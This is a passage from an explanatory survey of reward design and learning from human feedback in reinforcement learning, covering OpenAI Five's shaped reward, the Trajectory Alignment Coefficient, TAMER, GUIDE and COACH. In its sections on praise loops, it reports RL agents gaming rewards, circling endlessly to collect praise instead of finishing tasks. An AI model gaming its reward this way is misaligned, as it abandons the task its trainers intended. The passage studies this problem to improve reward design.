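Chance could explain part of this, since an average over ten agents per reward is noisy and noise pulls such correlations towards zero. The researchers therefore retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times each. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. With γ = 0.8, its agents were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over training, but with γ = 0.99 they were fed for only 5,000 to 20,000. A likely reason is that returns can be much larger in magnitude at γ = 0.99. An endless run of −1s adds up to −100, compared with −5 at γ = 0.8, so the agent's estimates have to move much further before they settle.

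Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers took 107 rewards that participants had written and that worked on easy layouts, and used them to train agents with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (DDQN, A2C and PPO). The rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, DDQN agents were fed for an average of 232,055 steps out of a million, while A2C agents averaged 107 steps. The best reward for both A2C and PPO was the plain task metric.

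The participants' own choices also support this. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked on easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. This test is easy to fail, because one such reward under one algorithm is enough, but some of the gaps were enormous. P20 gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

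Overfitting also makes research results hard to interpret. If a team tunes a reward using its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison favors the team's algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn.

### OpenAI Five, a success for hand shaping

The best-known counterexample is OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team wrote the reward by hand at the start of the project,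 based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the agent, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. The designers added rewards for events that players generally consider good. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
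| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Killing an enemy also earns reward through the large amounts of gold and experience it brings, so the penalty for a kill, which can look like a mistake, only reduces the total. To add it, someone had to notice that the reward function rewarded the same event several times.

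Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say that its guarantees do not apply. Destroying a barracks earns a larger reward than the one listed for winning. One protection against the agent chasing such rewards instead of winning is that each building can be destroyed only once. The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so neither team would gain anything if both spent the game peacefully collecting gold at the same rate.

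Two further adjustments required knowing how the agents learn. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events produce larger rewards, and without an adjustment training would have put too little weight on the opening. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so a reward at 40 minutes was worth about 13% of its listed value. They also used a setting called *team spirit* to control how much heroes shared their rewards. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, but little sharing early in training made it easier for each hero to learn from the results of its own actions.

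The discount factor γ also needed tuning. OpenAI reported raising it from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, which increased the delay at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes.

Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning and losing. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 for a hand-written program, and beat that program consistently. But it needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped reward and played the opening less well, although it learned to coordinate fights later in the game. The researchers also made this agent look an hour ahead and the other only three minutes, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward.

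The version of OpenAI Five that defeated amateur players had a bug in its reward that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25, according to OpenAI, as quoted in *jsevillamol's Shortform*. jsevillamol treats this as weak evidence that small errors in a goal do less damage than people often assume. That may be true of an error tied to one event, but an error that adds reward on every step, like P25's, gives the agent much more to gain.

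The project shows that specialists can write a successful dense reward without a formal guarantee, but this team had advantages that many designers lack. It knew both the game and the algorithm, trained the agent over ten months with a huge amount of computing power, and had an indisputable task metric in wins and losses. A driving researcher has no comparable metric for weighing a passenger's comfort against a late arrival.

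### Should a reward say how to do the task?

The OpenAI Five reward goes against well-known advice from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, they write that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. They suggest putting knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead.

Following this advice would not have hurt the participants in Hungry Thirsty, since the plain task metric was learnable and often worked best, but it would have made training much slower in Dota 2. Even Sutton and Barto depart from it for one of the agents in their book, adding a bonus to encourage exploration.

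Knox and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that an agent may need hints, but they want designers to write the hints separately from the true reward and to report the agent's results on both. Designers can then adjust the hints by trial and error, because changing them does not change the stated task. Designers may also revise the true reward if watching the agent has changed their minds about what counts as success, but Knox and colleagues object to revising it because the current one is hard for the agent to learn.

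### Tools that help designers check a reward

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* turns the comparison of a crash with a parked car into a score. A person who knows the task ranks several runs of behaviour, software ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, base it on a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

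(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. With four options there are six pairs, and the rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient is fairly high because it counts every pair equally, even though the one disagreement is about whether an unsafe car should be on the road.

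Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the runs being compared start from the same state or mix of states and have no fixed end. The designer can also calculate the score without training an agent, which is much quicker than trial and error.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the numbers, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding. However, the "expert" ranking of runs came from the task metric itself, so the coefficient measured how well each reward matched the right answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to make.

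In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners with advanced degrees the harder job of setting the reward weights for Lunar Lander. In this task, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags, and the reward is a weighted sum of eight features such as speed, tilt and engine use. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of video clips, and six also saw the coefficient. One of the researchers played the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs.

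Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. Agents trained on the game's default reward landed there 100% of the time. The groups were small and results varied widely within them. In the group without the coefficient, which had five participants, the 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with one reward that almost always worked and four that almost never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

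Other tools address rewards that work only in some layouts. *Inverse reward design* treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of the designer's true goal, and infers which goals could have led to it. In *divide-and-conquer reward design*, which Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan proposed in 2018, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and software infers a single reward consistent with all of them. With this method, P23 could have handled near and distant food separately. *Assisted reward design*, which Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Dragan proposed in 2021, searches for environments in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer.

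All of these tools still rely on a specialist to write rewards or choose the features that go into them. The Lunar Lander researchers also tried using software to set the weights for the eight features, which a specialist had chosen. They trained a reward model on the expert's 148 choices between clips, using a loss function based on the coefficient. Agents trained with this model landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as well as agents trained with the rewards that practitioners had tuned by hand using the coefficient.

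## TAMER: predicting a trainer's scalar feedback

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) replaces the hand-written reward function with feedback from a person, who watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict this feedback and does what it expects the person to approve of. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced the method in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* so that anyone who understands a task could teach it, including people who cannot program. The task may still have a score, but the agent never receives it, and only the researchers use it, to grade the result.

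### From a keypress to an action

The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. It fits this model by ordinary regression, predicting the trainer's signal from features of the state and action. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

The first difficulty is working out which action a trainer's keypress refers to. In the version of Tetris used to test TAMER, the agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge each placement while the next piece falls. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already acted again by the time a person reacts.

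TAMER therefore spreads each signal over several recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each action's share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls within its time slot. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, the shares are as follows:

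| When the action took place | Overlap with the delay window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The model then predicts the feedback for this weighted blend of actions. If it predicts 0.2 and the trainer's signal is 1, the error is 0.8, and the agent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may just have looked away or already be satisfied.

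The agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback and makes no random moves to explore. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted feedback eventually drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. This relies on the trainer to recognise poor actions, and Knox and Stone accept that an agent would need another way to explore if there were good actions the trainer did not know about.

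The predictions only have to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer would, even if the predicted values are inaccurate. The agent can therefore learn in small steps and still behave well after a few minutes.

A TAMER agent also never adds up future feedback, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. That setting was useless for the sparse reward of the ten-stage lock, but it can work with a human trainer because the trainer's feedback already takes later consequences into account, as a Q-value does. Someone who knows Tetris will disapprove of a placement that leaves a hole, even though the hole won't cause problems until several pieces later.

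### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. Knox and Stone told the trainers nothing about the features or the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of the Tetris trainers could not program.

Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) shows that the trainers got some coaching. A researcher read the Tetris instructions aloud to people from outside computer science. Between two practice periods, the researcher advised them to punish anything related to a habit they disliked. If the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, they should punish more and praise less until it did, then reward it heavily. Trainers could press a key several times to strengthen a signal. Whoever trained the best player won a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

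The Mountain Car instructions for AI students and postdocs were more demanding. The trainers first had to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal. They were also told that consistent, prompt and frequent feedback works best, which gave them a little knowledge of how the agent learns.

Knox and Stone compared the Tetris agents with published results for agents that learned from the game's own reward. These are some of them:

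| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest at first, but the best automatic method eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. More feedback would probably not have closed the gap. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. The figure of three games also leaves out the two runs each trainer spent practising before the one that counted.

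The Mountain Car results were closer. Each trainer taught three agents for 20 runs each, and the researchers treated the first agent as practice. They compared the later agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values from the task's reward. One version was tuned for the first three runs and the other for the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for five runs, after which it performed about as well.

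Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions of Sarsa(λ) throughout, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 runs. The four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other 15 or slightly better, although four people are too few to show whether that background matters.

Specialists still had to choose the features, the delay distribution and the size of the learning steps. In Tetris, the software also calculated the board that would result from each possible placement and gave the model the change in the board's features. The trainers were therefore judging a board that an expert had already described in useful terms.

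### Loops of praise

A simpler design would treat each keypress as an ordinary reward and let a standard algorithm add it up. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that nearly all the researchers who had tried this discounted future reward unusually heavily. Most of their systems set γ between 0.7 and 0.9, while designers of coded rewards rarely set it below 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its agent took a step every five milliseconds, so praise one second in the future still lost about 87% of its value.

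Trainers' habits explain why heavy discounting helped. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. In an earlier study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers praised more often than they punished during the first quarter of the session, when agents tend to be at their worst.

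An agent that maximizes total praise can exploit this generosity, as the bicycle agent exploited its reward code by riding in circles. If a trainer gives the lock agent 1 for each correct press and −1 for each wrong one, its old loop of nine correct presses and one deliberate mistake still earns 8 per lap. An agent that does not discount future rewards will therefore never open the lock.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. If it brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, staying in it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). An agent next to the goal will prefer to finish only if the praise for its last step, which ends the run, exceeds that value. At γ = 0.7, two presses of the praise key are enough. At 0.9 the trainer needs more than five, and at 0.99 more than fifty.

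To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers fitted a separate reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, then trained new agents on these models with different values of γ. At γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 models ended up failing to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible score. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

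The original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched video instructions, controlled a simulated robot and practised training it. Their task was then to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible" on a grid with 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with one of five values of γ, and a session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

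The researchers kept data from 42 of the 50 people. Success fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance. In 35 of the 42 cases, the feedback contained at least one loop that would trap an agent with γ = 1.

Some trainers seem to have adapted by punishing more. Everyone who taught an agent with γ = 0 gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked". But punishing more did not reliably prevent loops, since half of the trainers who mostly punished still created one.

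### What a short-sighted agent misses

Setting γ to 0 prevents praise loops, but the agent then learns what to do in each place without learning the task's goal, so the trainer has to judge every kind of step. Knox and Stone looked for a way to let the agent consider future rewards without causing praise loops.

They hid the end of the run from the agent so that reaching the goal would no longer stop the praise. When the robot reached the water, the software moved it back to the start and treated the move as an ordinary step. A trainer who is generous everywhere then does little harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy when the task never ends.

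They repeated the grid experiment in this form and kept data from 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Results were similar for all values of γ below 1, so looking ahead worked at least as well as not looking ahead.

Two further tests showed the advantage of γ = 0.99. In the first, the researchers started the successful agents from each of ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from every square. In the second, they blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Agents with different values of γ may have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could account for some of the gap in the first test.

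The method needs more from the specialist than TAMER does. The agent had a complete model of what every action would do, and it updated its estimate for all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, which would be impossible in a large task. When the researchers used an algorithm that mostly updated nearby squares, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 93. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because it soon gave squares near the robot positive values while distant ones stayed at zero, so the robot had little reason to leave.

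### Deep TAMER and Bowling

TAMER's early tasks all relied on a short list of useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn directly from the screen of the Atari game *Bowling*.

Two consecutive frames of the game contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many for the agent to learn to interpret from a few minutes of keypresses. Before the session, the researchers therefore trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, on frames from random play. The compressed version had 100 numbers, so during the session the agent only had to learn how these numbers and its actions related to the trainer's feedback.

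Deep TAMER also learns more from each keypress by storing the feedback with the actions it might refer to and training on these examples repeatedly. Warnell and colleagues assumed that feedback came between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the action, a much wider window than in Mountain Car. The agent still chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores future feedback.

After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than people do, and often better than its trainer, evidently because judging a throw is easier than making one. Warnell and colleagues cite agents from 2016 that learned from the game's score, took on the order of days to train, and reached between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270. Their own agent needed only a few thousand steps and could learn on an ordinary laptop.

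This result was impressive for its time, but it came from a single game, and probably a favourable one, since a trainer can see within seconds whether a throw went well. The agents being compared also had different kinds of help. The older agents had to discover from the score what a good throw was, while the Deep TAMER agent got feedback from someone who already knew.

### Continuous feedback and a substitute for the trainer

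More recent work has changed both the signal and the way the agent uses it. *GUIDE* (2024) criticises earlier methods for relying on discrete feedback, and lets a person rate the agent continuously as it acts. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) contrasts TAMER's three values (−1, 0 and 1) with a sliding scale from −1 to 1. This slightly overstates the difference, because Knox and Stone's trainers could press a key repeatedly to show stronger approval. But a scale lets someone express mild approval directly, without converting it into a number of keypresses.

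GUIDE works in two phases. In the first, the software adds the person's ratings to the task's own sparse reward, and the agent learns from the total. Meanwhile, a separate neural network learns to predict the ratings from the agent's states and actions. In the second phase, the person leaves and this network supplies the ratings.

Both TAMER and GUIDE build a model of the trainer. A TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating, while GUIDE makes the predicted ratings part of the reward that a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises. A GUIDE agent can therefore learn from real success as well as from approval. But praise loops also become possible again, and whoever sets the discount factor has to consider them.

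Replacing the person with a model is also difficult because, as *GUIDE* points out, people's standards often change during training. Trainers may, for instance, expect more as the agent improves, a change that the COACH method builds into its interpretation of feedback. A network trained on the whole session may therefore treat two ratings of 0.6 as equal when one meant "good for a beginner" and the other meant "good". Pref-GUIDE keeps the real-time ratings but converts them into preferences between pieces of behaviour. A preference depends only on which piece was rated higher, so it is less sensitive to what a particular number meant at the time.

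### Tired trainers and readable faces

TAMER needs the trainer's attention for the whole session, but people's attention fades. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report that in several earlier TAMER studies trainers gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later.

The damage is limited because a TAMER agent does not treat silence as disapproval and can keep using what it has learned. But an agent that still behaves badly needs more feedback, and researchers have tried to encourage trainers to give it. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Knox and others made the agent behave worse whenever feedback became less frequent. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents performed worse. In another, the software showed trainers how their agents ranked against other people's, which led to more feedback and better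 agents.

Li and colleagues then took TAMER to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each had up to 15 minutes to train an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. They came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and had no practice beforehand. Most of these lay trainers managed the task, but the researchers discarded data from 63 people (11%). Some had misunderstood the instructions or alternated praise and punishment at random, and others had interrupted their relatives. Three had never played the game and could not tell whether the agent was doing well.

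The game also shows how much faster an agent can learn from a good trainer. An agent trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points in 12 runs, while an ordinary Sarsa agent needed about 500. A more elaborate automatic agent got close to the best possible score, about 149 points, after 300 runs. As in Tetris, the human-trained agent improved quickly at first but did not reach the highest final score.

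The museum study mainly examined whether a trainer's facial expressions could replace keypresses. A camera filmed every participant, and the researchers told about half of them that happy and sad expressions would help train the agent. Only the keypresses actually trained it, because reading faces reliably in real time was too hard in a busy museum. Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the video whether a person had been giving positive or negative feedback.

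The predictions were more accurate for people told to use facial expressions, who tended to exaggerate them. Competition between members of a group raised the accuracy further. In a simulation, an agent learned from the predicted feedback alone, although Li and colleagues expect it would need a better predictor to perform well.

Facial expressions can therefore carry some of the same information as keypresses, at least when the trainer is trying to be expressive. They might not make training less tiring, though. Li and colleagues left out the practice session because they worried that people would get tired of making faces. The network also needed keypresses to learn what the expressions meant, so someone still had to press the keys first.

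## COACH: scalar feedback that depends on what the agent already does

A TAMER agent fits a single prediction to all the feedback for an action in a given situation. That makes sense if a trainer always scores the same behaviour the same way, but people use a reward button much less consistently.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The learning algorithm treated each reward as feedback on the robot's last action, but the trainers also used rewards to show what they wanted it to do next. Someone might give a reward when the robot was facing a bowl, hoping that it would pick the bowl up, and the algorithm would credit whatever action came before. Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action, and in a second study it learned significantly better on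 several measures.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also found that people changed how they rewarded the robot as they formed an idea of how it learned. Some trainers use rewards simply to encourage the learner, though this became less common when researchers gave people a separate button for encouragement.

### Incentives or messages

A toddler who gets candy for using the toilet could conclude that the toilet is a good source of candy or that using it is the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which conclusion people have in mind when they teach. Loops of praise distinguish the two views, because only a teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives, rather than messages, has a reason to avoid creating them.

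In the first experiment, 39 participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice, without stepping on the four garden tiles at the bottom right. Each participant saw 24 dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move. They rated each move on a slider from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

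On average, a dog that walked up, up, right, down, down and left, crossing the garden and returning to the start, would have earned 1.20 in total, and it could earn that again on every lap. The researchers also asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would like. For instance, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two rounds of praise to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

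The participants fell into two main groups. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected of people sending messages. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned endless praise by walking back and forth. When the researchers asked beforehand what the dog had to learn, 11 of these 16 had mentioned the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these 11 may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first.

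A shock seems more like an incentive and a scolding more like a message, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people and two scales. One scale had only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other had only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

Each dog in these experiments moved only once, so participants could not see a dog exploit a loop. In later experiments, participants taught a single dog over time or trained real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward, and Ho and colleagues report that the strong bias towards sending messages remained. People on the receiving end seem to think similarly. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear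 message to work as well as a harmful one.

### The same step, praised or punished

If feedback is a message, it may depend on what the trainer has already seen the learner do. Trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, but this could be a response to the improvement or just fatigue. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations.

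Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight across them, an "alright" dog took a long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. The researchers told each participant how well the dog had already learned the task and showed examples of all three behaviours. The dog then made three runs, ignoring all feedback. In the first two it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third it was always alright. The table shows how participants rated the first step of the third run, on a scale from −50 to 50.

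| First two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the third was better) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (so the third was the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (so the third was worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

All three groups rated the same step after the same number of runs, so fatigue cannot explain the difference. People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. An algorithm that fits one fixed score to each action would have to average these ratings, and the average would not match any group's ratings.

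### Feedback as an advantage

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves in this way. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each one.

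Suppose the green cells, the long way and the shortest route have Q-values of 2, 6 and 10. The dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If it usually crosses the green cells, V is 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.6, so the long way has an advantage of 6 − 2.6 = 3.4. The table gives the advantage of each route for three dogs with different habits.

| Route taken | Dog usually crosses the green cells | Dog usually takes the long way | Dog usually takes the shortest route |
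|---|---|---|---|
| Green cells | −0.6 | −4 | −7.4 |
| Long way | 3.4 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Shortest route | 7.4 | 4 | 0.6 |

MacGlashan and colleagues name three patterns that behaviour analysts teach to trainers, and all three appear here. Under *diminishing returns*, praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it. The shortest route's advantage, for example, falls from 7.4 to 0.6. Under *differential feedback*, bigger improvements earn bigger rewards, so the dog that usually crosses the green cells gets more for the shortest route than for the long way. In *policy shaping*, which does not involve potentials despite its name, the trainer rewards a mediocre action, such as taking the long way, while it is an improvement and punishes it later.

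The participants' ratings match the advantage only loosely. If they matched it closely, a dog that keeps taking the long way would get about 0, but people gave it −18.3. The dog that got worse would also have had the lowest ratings, but it didn't. The mismatch may be because people compared the dog's behaviour with the goal they had been given as well as with its past behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

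The advantage must also average zero in every state when actions are weighted by how often the agent chooses them. Nearly all TAMER trainers gave more praise than punishment, so their feedback cannot have been a pure advantage either.

### Putting a person in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is software that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions with positive estimates and less likely to repeat those with negative ones.

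COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, each signal f changes θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that most quickly raises the probability of action a in state s, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on the actions it takes more often.

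MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. This still holds if the trainer is too generous or too harsh in a state, as long as the error is the same for every action there. The trainer cannot see the agent's action probabilities and has to judge them from its behaviour.

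### When a satisfied trainer stops pressing

The two ways of interpreting feedback differ most clearly when a trainer stops giving it. Suppose an agent learning the first stage of the ten-stage lock presses left, the correct button, 25 times. The trainer gives 1 for the first five presses, then, satisfied, gives 0 for the next 20.

An agent that averages all 25 signals for the correct button gets 5/25 = 0.2. If the right-hand button, which is the wrong one, had earned one 1 and one 0 by accident, its average would be 0.5. The agent would then switch to the wrong button because the trainer, already happy with the agent's use of the correct button, had mostly given it 0s.

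A COACH agent with a single policy parameter h could press left with probability 1/(1 + e^−h). After each left press, the update adds α · f · (1 − probability of left) to h. If h starts at 0 and α = 1, the five rewards raise the probability of pressing left from 50% to 62%, 71%, 76%, 80% and then 83%. The next twenty signals are zero, so the probability stays at 83%.

TAMER avoids this problem because it ignores silence instead of counting it as a score of 0. But it can still go wrong if the trainer's praise weakens, because one mild reward lowers the average of several strong ones. In COACH, any reward makes the action more likely.

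A method called Advise offers another solution. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it treats each signal as a "right" or "wrong" label from a trainer who labels correctly with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and five "right" labels, Advise's probability that the action is right is 99.9%, and it stays there if the trainer then gives no feedback. Policy shaping would cause problems, however, because if a trainer praised the long way round five times while the dog was improving, Advise would need five "wrong" labels to return to 50%.

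### A robot that learned in two minutes

Feedback is usually rare and late, so COACH also needs a way to link it to earlier actions. It uses an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the agent has recently done. At every step the software updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), followed by θ ← θ + αfe.

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, each feedback signal affects only one action, and near 1 it affects a long series of actions. To allow for reaction time, s and a come from a fixed number of steps earlier.

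MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera that chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave +1, −1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. For the first two signals, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in less than half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 gave credit to nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

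The robot learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried to teach it. Three were simple reactions, such as driving towards a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near. Another was to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top, and the trainer taught each half separately. The trainer taught the last behaviour using *lure training*, a technique borrowed from animal trainers. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where the trainer gave feedback of +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

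A TAMER agent learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It divided each signal among actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it could not credit the whole trip behind the lure. It also tended to forget earlier lessons. To reproduce this in a separate test, the researchers taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying still below that for driving forward.

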